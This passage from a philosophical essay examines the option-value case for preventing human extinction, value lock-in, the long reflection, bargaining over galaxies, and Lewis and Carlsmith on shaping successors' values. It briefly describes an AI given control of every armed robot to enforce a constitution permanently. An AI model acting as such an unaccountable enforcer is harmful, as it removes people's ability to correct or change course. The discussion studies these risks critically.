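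In MacAskill's example, too, someone who let humanity end would, by their own estimate, have an 80% chance of being right. If successors are equally reliable whichever answer is true, handing them the decision is an improvement only if they are right more than 80% of the time. MacAskill points out that research can be valuable without making anyone certain. That is true for people who will weigh the results against what they already believe, but it does not show that we should hand the decision to someone less reliable than our own best guess.

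### Who would be choosing

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the argument is sound but weak. To hold back from colonising space on moral grounds, successors would need good values and an accurate idea of what colonisation would be like, and they would have to resist strong economic incentives and stop any single group from setting out alone. Modest progress on each would not be enough. A civilisation that managed all this would probably have colonised space fairly well anyway. Indifferent or malicious agents would not hold back, and most of the expected harm comes from futures they control.

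They illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose we don't know whether careful reflection would lead us to a view focused on preventing harm or to a balanced view that also values creating good things. Nor do we know whether the future will belong to good actors, who share whatever view we would reach, or to indifferent ones. Each of the four combinations is equally likely, and colonising space has these values:

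| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on preventing harm | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. Good actors who accepted the harm-focused view would not colonise space, so the −10 would become 0 and the average would rise to −1.25. Stopping the indifferent actors in the same row would raise the average by 25, ten times as much, but they don't want to stop. In a fuller model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value at 0.07.

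*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis, objects that successors need both the ability and the motivation to change course. A contented tyrant lacks the motivation, and conscientious people in a disorganised civilisation may lack the ability. Where successors have both, the future is probably good already. The thesis allows for a few exceptions, but adds that the option to end humanity is also dangerous, because if a small group could use it when the future looked terrible, another could use it when the future looked wonderful.

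*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* states the same objection in its title. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who says the worst futures will probably come about because events pass a point of no return, not because careful people reflect for years and choose badly. It also quotes DiGiovanni's point that civilisations separated by astronomical distances would find it hard to coordinate on anything. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises the possibility of lock-in within this century, after which one set of values or institutions would persist for an extremely long time, so humanity could survive but no longer be able to choose a different future.

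To put the objection into the formula, suppose successors always expand if expansion is good, but hold back only with probability b if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 5 + 40b. If b is close to zero, as the objection implies, waiting sacrifices some value for almost no benefit. But b only has to exceed one eighth for waiting to be better than expanding now. The objection therefore depends on how rarely a civilisation would stop when it should. A long reflection, in which a secure civilisation works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, would be an attempt to make stopping more likely in those cases.

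Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important. Our descendants might discover, perhaps through infinite ethics, that we were wrong about which harms to worry about. People might also be more likely to embrace creating good things in futures where there is more good to create. A reader of the essay remarked that the objection applies to keeping options open by preventing extinction, but not to every other way of doing so. Preventing a permanent dictatorship, for example, would keep options open for people who might use them.

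### Other reasons to want humanity to survive

Brauner and Grosse-Holz support reducing extinction risk mainly on other grounds. They expect future agents' concern for the world to overlap with ours or to be irrelevant to it, but seldom to be its exact opposite. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no particular dislike of happy lives. They also give three reasons that could persuade even a pessimist:

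- If humanity died out, another species, aliens or an AI system might colonise space instead, and do it worse.
- The universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve.
- Work against extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes and encourages cooperation. By a rough estimate, preventing those catastrophes has about half the long-run benefit of avoiding extinction itself.

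Critics reply that our successors could know more than we do without making the future good. Someone who gives special weight to extreme suffering may think that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a good future needs several factors at once. If so, it may be much harder to create than suffering, even on views that give extreme suffering no special weight.

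The critics also test the first reason in the list. Suppose human colonisation would be bad, and that if we died out, others would colonise space with probability p. Our survival then prevents something worse only if colonisation by others would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours. If p is 20%, that means more than five times as bad, and we know almost nothing about what other civilisations would do. The critics don't recommend causing extinction. They would rather spend the money on improving the futures in which we survive.

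Brauner and Grosse-Holz prefer human colonisation partly because what we would value on reflection probably depends on human culture and the structure of the human brain. But posthumans might have neither. An uploaded mind that had merged with thousands of others might be as foreign to us as an alien, so this reason is weakest for the exotic futures that are hardest to value.

### If there is nothing to find out

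The formula assumes that expansion is worth either +100 or −80 and that successors might discover which. If the question has an answer, q is the probability that they choose in line with it. But if the value of an exotic future is indeterminate, they may have nothing to discover.

*Moral Uncertainty* describes the leader of a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria prevention or better conditions for hens. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions don't matter. She gives a 1% chance to the view that keeping a hen out of a cage for its whole life, about a year, is worth a hundredth of a healthy year of human life. If that view is right, the hens are by far the better cause, so she should pay up to $3.7 million to find out whether it is. But if both valuations are admissible and neither is correct, she can't learn which to use by doing more research.

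Suppose expansion is likewise worth 100 on one sharpening and −80 on another. Successors can still wait, debate and decide, with these results:

| | First sharpening | Second sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Expand now | 100 | −80 |
| Wait, then expand | 95 | −85 |
| Never expand | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide against it | −5 | −5 |

Whatever the successors choose, we could have made the same choice and avoided the losses from waiting. As Fisher argues about learning, postponing a decision gains nothing if no information will arrive.

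However, we may not know whether the question has an answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it does, and that successors would find the answer if it exists and decide against expansion otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 45 − 0.7 × 5 = 10 on both sharpenings, so it is determinately better than never expanding. Any chance above 10% would be enough for this. Waiting is determinately better than expanding now only if the chance is above 75%, because expansion is worth so much on the first sharpening. So the argument can hold even if we seriously doubt that there is anything to learn. However, these figures assume that the successors never make a mistake.

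Successors may also help without answering the question. In the example of the familiar and exotic futures, the value of survival was unsettled because survivors might reach the exotic one. If successors could reliably steer towards the familiar future, worth 10, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would gain 0.1 on every sharpening. They would need control over events and some caution, but no new insight into value. They might also invent a new kind of future that is better than extinction on every sharpening.

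### Answering by changing the concept

In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They had learned a good deal about Pluto and similar objects nearby, but they had not discovered that people who called it a planet in 1950 were mistaken. Our successors might redefine "welfare" in the same way. After living with merged minds for a thousand years, they might adopt a concept on which merging is clearly good for people, and this might become common knowledge.

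If we count successors as right whenever their choice fits their own concepts, q can rise to 1 without their choosing any better. A civilisation could make its expansion a success by changing what it means by "success". We therefore need a standard that successors cannot change. Our present concept cannot be that standard, because we have assumed that it gives no answer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want successors to decide well by our own "(reflected) lights", but they accept that different processes of reflection might give different results.

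If so, q may have several values. Suppose two acceptable processes lead to different standards, and successors have a 90% chance of choosing rightly by the first standard but a 30% chance by the second. Waiting is then worth 36 by the first standard and −18 by the second, so the disagreement about what is good remains as a disagreement about who counts as wise.

Economists have considered a milder version of this problem. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives a value for conservation from uncertainty about what future people will prefer. Townspeople who are unsure whether their grandchildren will love a wetland have a good reason to keep it, because their grandchildren will be the ones who use it, and they can expect to have grandchildren whatever they decide. A longtermist has no such fixed group to consult, because whether humanity survives, and in what form,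 determines who will exist and what they will prefer.

### Does their verdict bind us?

Suppose a woman's will leaves "my books" to her niece and everything else to her nephew. She owned a few hundred printed books and 3,000 electronic ones, and she never considered whether "my books" included the electronic ones. A court can rule that the niece gets them, and the family should accept the ruling. The ruling has authority because the family needs a decision and lives under a legal system that can provide one, even though the court has not discovered a fact about what the woman meant.

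Our successors could settle what happens to the galaxy in much the same way, because someone will have to decide and they will be there. They may also have a special claim to decide how their own lives go. That claim would give us a reason to respect their choices if they exist, but not a reason to make sure that they exist. And a ruling on an open question doesn't show that the people who left it open should have ruled the same way. Even if we learned that our successors would choose to merge, that wouldn't show that we were wrong to be undecided.

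A verdict carries more authority when it is evidence of a fact, as a doctor's diagnosis is, but its weight as evidence also depends on how the judges came to exist. The critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that cultures which discourage reproduction tend to leave few descendants, so any civilisation that lasts will probably approve of lasting. Suppose there is a 95% chance that successors would say they were glad humanity survived if survival was good, and a 90% chance if it was bad. Hearing that they were glad should raise our confidence that survival was good from 50% to only about 51%. Hearing that they wished humanity had not survived would be much stronger evidence, and should lower our confidence from 50% to about 33%.

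A commenter on the essay about option value said that the argument works best when the options being kept open are one's own. A woman who postpones a career decision can expect to care about roughly the same things next year, though even she might become more selfish. Humanity is a different agent from any of its members, and may use its options for purposes they would hate. The commenter imagined paperclip maximisers that delay filling the universe with paperclips while they consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. Their reflection would not reassure anyone who cares about something else.

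The option-value argument also looks circular. On this argument, we should rely on wiser successors because we cannot evaluate unfamiliar minds, but the successors may themselves be unfamiliar minds, and calling them wiser is an evaluation. This alone does not defeat the argument. A patient can choose a good surgeon without knowing how to operate, by asking about training and how earlier patients did. Similarly, we can ask whether our successors know more facts, reason consistently, hear all sides and remain free to change their minds, and we can test them on questions we can answer.

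But these tests only rule out bad judges. They would let us reject a civilisation that was content with its torture chambers. Suppose two civilisations passed every test, and one was delighted to have merged into a single mind while the other was delighted to have refused. To say which was wiser, we would already need to know whether merging was a good idea.

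## Is it better to keep deliberating than to fix values now?

Nobody has to decide today which of those two civilisations would be wiser. People could keep debating merging for centuries before anyone did it on a large scale, unless somebody made the choice permanent first.

### How values could become permanent

Rulers have often tried to make their values last. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared. But rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and invasions and inventions upset what they built. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that technology could remove most of these obstacles within our lifetimes:

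- *Death.* Digital minds do not age. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- *Disagreement between generations.* People who design their successors can choose what those successors want. A dictator who did this would need no secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve.
- *Changes of heart.* A zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence would ever shake his faith, and add a desire to stay that way.
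- *New inventions.* A society that had already discovered nearly everything would face few surprises.
- *Conquest.* One power might rule the world. Or star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled each one first could keep it.

The rulers of the world could also make laws last by building an AI whose goal was to enforce a constitution, giving it control of every armed robot, and storing copies of it in many places. As the AI learned, the rulers could restart the original version to check that its successor had not drifted. Forethought compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

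The ghosts of Madison and Hamilton could help with questions the two men had thought about. If someone asked whether a mind that is run a billion times gets one vote or a billion, they would have to make a new decision, because neither they nor the text they wrote ever contained an answer that could be preserved. When a constitution uses words with open texture, such as "person" or "welfare", preserving it in this way makes the interpreter's authority to apply those words permanent, but doesn't fix how they will be applied.

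Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run future before then and much less afterwards. Under this definition, a locked-in society can still be able to change. For example, it could be ruled by an immortal dictator who could give up power at any moment but never will. The definition also makes lock-in a matter of degree.

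A government could come to hold power permanently without planning that far ahead. It might secure its power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting through ten of them, and it would eventually fall. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

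The economist Robin Hanson doubts that value lock-in could last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. But the Earth will stay habitable for about that long, so a lock-in that lasted until then would still be long enough to worry a longtermist.

### Three proposals for staying open

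The best-known proposal is the long reflection, which Toby Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to almost nothing, then reflect on what is valuable before settling other star systems. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes suggested durations ranging from centuries to millions of years.

An early description collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* presents the long reflection as a "convergent goal" that people with very different values could all support. This is plausible for people who are unsure of their values or expect to lose a struggle over the future, but someone who expects to win has less reason to agree. Forethought acknowledges that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless, since a liberal society that leaves everything open might one day become fascist.

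MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general aim, which he calls viatopia. This is a stage from which society could steer itself towards a near-best future. Existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. We can aim for viatopia without knowing what a near-best future would look like.

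The comparison works because flour and onions go into most meals. If it is indeterminate which futures are near-best, a society could be on track for a near-best future under some precise definitions of "best" while heading away from one under others. To be on track under all of them, it would have to keep very different futures within reach, or find a future that does well under every definition.

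MacAskill also lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Countries might agree, for example, on rules for using the asteroids that lapse after 50 years. Such rules avoid both anarchy and a permanent settlement made in ignorance, but they lapse only if the people who have benefited from them allow it. Expiry dates are also less useful for decisions with lasting effects, since a new kind of mind created under a 50-year licence would still exist after the licence ended.

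### Finding out, working out and deciding

The residents of an island are considering a bridge to the mainland. They might hold meetings to find out whether the bridge would survive a storm. They have always said that the island should be "a place where people know each other", so they might also meet to work out what this commitment implies about a bridge. If they still disagree after learning all they can from the facts and their commitments, they need a fair procedure, such as a vote, so that even the losers can accept the result.

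People who recommend a long reflection usually see it as a way to discover which futures are better. But if it is indeterminate whether a human or a posthuman future is better, we can't discover which one is. We could still learn a lot, including what posthumans would be like, which futures are better on every sharpening of "better", and whether the comparison really is indeterminate. But we may run out of such discoveries long before a million years have passed.

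Working out our commitments is also useful up to a point. Someone who says that only human lives matter learns something about her values when she realises that she would still love a neighbour who turned out to be made of silicon. But eventually she will reach cases that her commitments do not cover. The islanders never meant their phrase about knowing each other to cover people who visit every weekend, so if they decide that these visitors count, they are adding to their commitments.

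When a question of value is indeterminate, the decision still needs to be legitimate, and legitimacy may matter even more. Someone who knows the right answer to a question has at least some claim to be heeded, but nobody is an expert on which of several equally admissible answers to adopt, so it matters more that the people affected have a say.

However, if the aim of deliberation is legitimacy rather than discovery, there is more reason to make decisions that people can reopen than to hold a long debate and then make one irrevocable choice. Another thousand years of debate might bring a scientist closer to the truth, but it would not make a fair vote fairer. Later generations also have no reason to treat the result of a vote as a discovery, so the islanders' grandchildren can close the bridge without showing that anyone made a mistake.

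### Would reflection bring people together?

In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people, even under reasonably good conditions, would arrive at the correct view of what makes a future good and want to act on it. They think present agreement is misleading, partly because people have strong incentives to conform. For example, the Mormon Church practised polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

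People have also done very little reflecting so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot in directions that differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

Superintelligent advisers could correct everyone's factual errors and bad logic, which would remove many disagreements. But people might restrict the advice they asked for, as politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook. They might also ignore the advice they got. If a man learned that after a thousand years of reflection he would see no reason to favour his wife over a stranger, he would probably keep favouring her anyway.

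Even if there are independent moral facts and people agree about them, they might not act on them. Many people believe that they ought to give more to charity but don't. Others would rather not hear the argument, in case it persuades them. Wealth wouldn't necessarily make people generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

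Past moral progress is the most encouraging evidence that reflection works, but values that changed at random would also look like progress to the people who held the latest ones. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread by historical accident rather than through reflection, or because they suit industrial economies, or because countries conformed to make trade and peace easier. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect progress to continue once machines do most of the work.

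Even where progress was real, it often depended on victims who could protest. Enslaved people and women campaigned for their own rights, but chickens cannot, and neither could digital servants designed to be unable to complain. Past progress may therefore be least informative about unfamiliar minds.

Hanson worries that values are already drifting in a harmful direction. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that a culture stays well adapted only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough pressure to weed out bad ones. This is a reason to doubt that open-ended change will improve our values. It is a weaker reason to fix our current values, since the same drift produced them. Adaptation is also a poor guide to value, because a cruel culture can spread by conquering kinder ones. If values are partly indeterminate, some drift will be neither improvement nor decline,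 and we would need to guard only against drift towards things that are bad under every way of making our values precise.

Reflection may not lead even one person to a single set of values. A woman who spends ten years in a monastery and then ten in a busy hospital might end up with different priorities than if she had done these in the opposite order, even if she learned all the same facts. We would have to reflect to decide which order is better for reflecting, and our conclusion could likewise depend on the order of our own experiences. Asking her whether she approves of the process that formed her would not help much, because almost any process, including brainwashing, can produce people who approve of it.

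Richard Ngo has defended moral indefinability, the view that every ethical theory is incomplete, intolerably vague or inconsistent. If he is right, people who reflect have to choose which defect to accept, and they may choose differently, so they are even less likely to arrive at the same values. A similar problem arises in deciding which informed adviser should define one person's good, but here the result would govern everyone.

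Still, the different conclusions that reflection could reach may have a lot in common. If the woman would condemn torture whichever order she chose, we can condemn it without first settling the order. Reflection could then rule out many futures without selecting one.

### A good deal without agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose nine tenths of people want a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way and do not care what happens elsewhere. The other tenth want as much happiness as possible in all 20 billion galaxies within reach. Each group could get the following share of its ideal future, judged by its own standard:

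| How they decide | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| The majority bans all settlement outside the Milky Way | 100% | about 0% |
| Each group gets galaxies in proportion to its numbers | 100% | 10% |
| The groups trade | 100% | nearly 100% |

A trade works well here because the groups want different things. If the majority wanted to fill every galaxy with temples, it would have no spare galaxies to trade, and the shares would stay at 90% and 10%. People with similar values can have the least to gain from trade. If two groups each want to devote the universe to worshipping a different god, they may find no compromise that satisfies either.

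Trade can also deal with indeterminacy. Suppose the two groups' standards correspond to two admissible sharpenings of "a good future". The deal in the bottom row is close to the best possible future by both standards, so nobody has to find out which is correct or choose between them. Similarly, the islanders might build a footbridge, which would let people reach a hospital but keep out the traffic.

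These arguments helped raise MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. The estimate is still low because people can use threats when they bargain. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture a great many of them unless Bob pays her. On views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

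Bargaining also leaves out people who have nothing to offer. If a small group holds all the power, it has no need to trade with anyone else. The outcome depends on when people bargain, since those who are still poor may give up distant galaxies for comfort and security, but may want the galaxies too once they are rich.

### Who deliberates, and by what rules?

Hanson objects to a long reflection mainly because it would need a world government. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him as saying that irreversible change mostly comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, so preventing it for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If any small group could veto ending the pause, the pause might never end, which would be a form of the lock-in it was meant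 to prevent.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could damage our rationality and capacity for moral progress. That seems possible, because people who cannot try new ways of living lose an important source of evidence about them.

Readers responding to Hanson's objection argued that even an endless pause would be better than extinction, or than a society of digital minds that had gradually lost their values to competition. They also pointed out that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution. One commenter preferred unrestrained competition between digital minds to a permanent reflection. Another noted that AI will probably transform the world within a century or two, so a reflection that takes many centuries might finish too late to matter.

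A better reply is that people could agree to put off only a few specific acts, such as claiming other star systems, and go on inventing, trading and moving house. Even this might need strict enforcement, because a single group that broke the agreement could end the deliberation for everyone. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy we can reach.

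Any deliberation also needs rules, and the rules favour some outcomes over others. If ending a pause requires unanimity, the pause will probably continue. If a simple majority can ban whatever it dislikes, minorities may lose things that matter enormously to them. The rule about who takes part has an especially large effect. Suppose 90 islanders want the bridge and 110 do not. They reject it, and the island stays as it was. If they had built it anyway, 40 opponents might have moved away and 60 commuters might have moved in. A second vote would then have gone 150 to 70 in favour, so either decision would have had majority support afterwards.

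Digital minds make this problem much worse, because someone could copy themselves a million times before the vote. We would have to decide how to count votes before people started copying themselves, and so before the deliberation that was supposed to settle such questions. Some procedures are still better than others. We can reject one that excludes nearly everyone affected, and we can let participants change the rules, provided that no one can do so by creating supporters.

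People might also leave the question to superintelligent AI. Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI will very likely eventually reason about ethics better than any human can. If so, we could ask it which futures are best and let it decide which to pursue.

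We can't check a verdict on merging minds the way passengers can check whether a car has taken them to the right address. AI also seems better suited to predicting what a merged mind would be like, and to finding contradictions in what we say we value, than to judging whether merging is good. If that is indeterminate, there is no answer for a superintelligent system to discover, and its intelligence gives it no special claim to decide.

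### Shaping the people who come later

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with the power to choose the values of all its descendants. He called the few people who would do the choosing "conditioners". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the book because advanced AI could put people now alive in a similar position.

Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, and argued that without belief in objective value, all rule is tyranny. In his example, a Roman father who sincerely believes that it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, is like an old bird teaching a young one to fly, because the same standard binds them both. A father who teaches this without believing it, because he finds his son's belief useful, is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about.

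If Lewis is right, anyone who shapes another person's views on a question of value that has no settled answer is a tyrant. Carlsmith observes that this reasoning would condemn ordinary parents if there were no objective morality. A mother deciding whether to teach her son to share cannot rely on what he would want on reflection, because a small child has no complete set of values. Carlsmith compares the child to clay, and thinks adults are still partly clay too. We change each other's values through friendship, argument and art, and few of us regard this as oppression.

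Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways of influencing future values: creating someone with particular values and changing the values of someone who already exists. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will love only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy. Creating Bob does not enslave him, even if you knew exactly what he would choose, because he acts on his own motives and is glad to exist. If Alice already existed, breaking into her house and rewiring her brain to make her love joy would be very different, because she already has values and does not want to lose them.

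This distinction does not make it acceptable to create any kind of person. Carlsmith describes a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. No copy has lost any earlier values, and each may be delighted to exist. The wrong seems closer to rigging the vote on the bridge, because the dictator has settled an open question for everyone by making sure that nobody will ever want to reopen it.

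If we refuse to influence later generations, their values will still come from chance, natural selection and whoever else tries to influence them, so refusing does not free us from responsibility. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer these sources, since undirected nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. But he thinks we would need to become much wiser before making any irrevocable choice, and that the process of choosing should be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

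Parents often teach their children definite values and also teach them to argue back. We could do the same for our successors, although a willingness to reconsider is itself a value that someone would have to choose for them. Knowing which other values we could choose would also help. The philosopher John Danaher has proposed a systematic study of the values that societies could hold, including ones that none has held yet. Such a study would not rank these values, but it could stop designers from mistaking the few value systems they know for the whole range.

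### What we can rule out already

Some judgments are secure enough to act on now. If the islanders discover that the ferry captain beats his crew, they can stop him before they finish debating the bridge. Similarly, prolonging a discussion about values does not help someone who is being tortured.

Fixing a prohibition is safest when the thing it forbids is bad however we make our concepts of value precise. A permanent ban on torturing people for fun would sacrifice almost nothing of value, whichever precise meaning we gave "welfare". A permanent ban on merging minds might prevent a disaster under one precise meaning and sacrifice most of the future's value under another. People can therefore treat the two bans differently without a complete theory of value.

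Carlsmith draws a similar line between stopping violence and enforcing agreement. Suppose a Nazi is about to shoot five children, and the only way to stop him is with a dart whose drug will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks firing it is permissible. Firing the same dart at a law-abiding neighbour who wants nothing except to stack boxes of paperclips in her garden would be very different, because she isn't hurting anyone, even if her values are as strange to us as the Nazi's.

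Forethought warns that even a worldwide commitment to only minimal moral norms could lead step by step to a much more extensive lock-in. An authority strong enough to prevent torture in every star system would also be strong enough to prevent many other things. It would also have to decide what counts as torture for minds we have never met, such as one that feels only greater and lesser degrees of bliss. The ban on torture could be permanent, but the authority to decide which minds it protects should probably come up for renewal.
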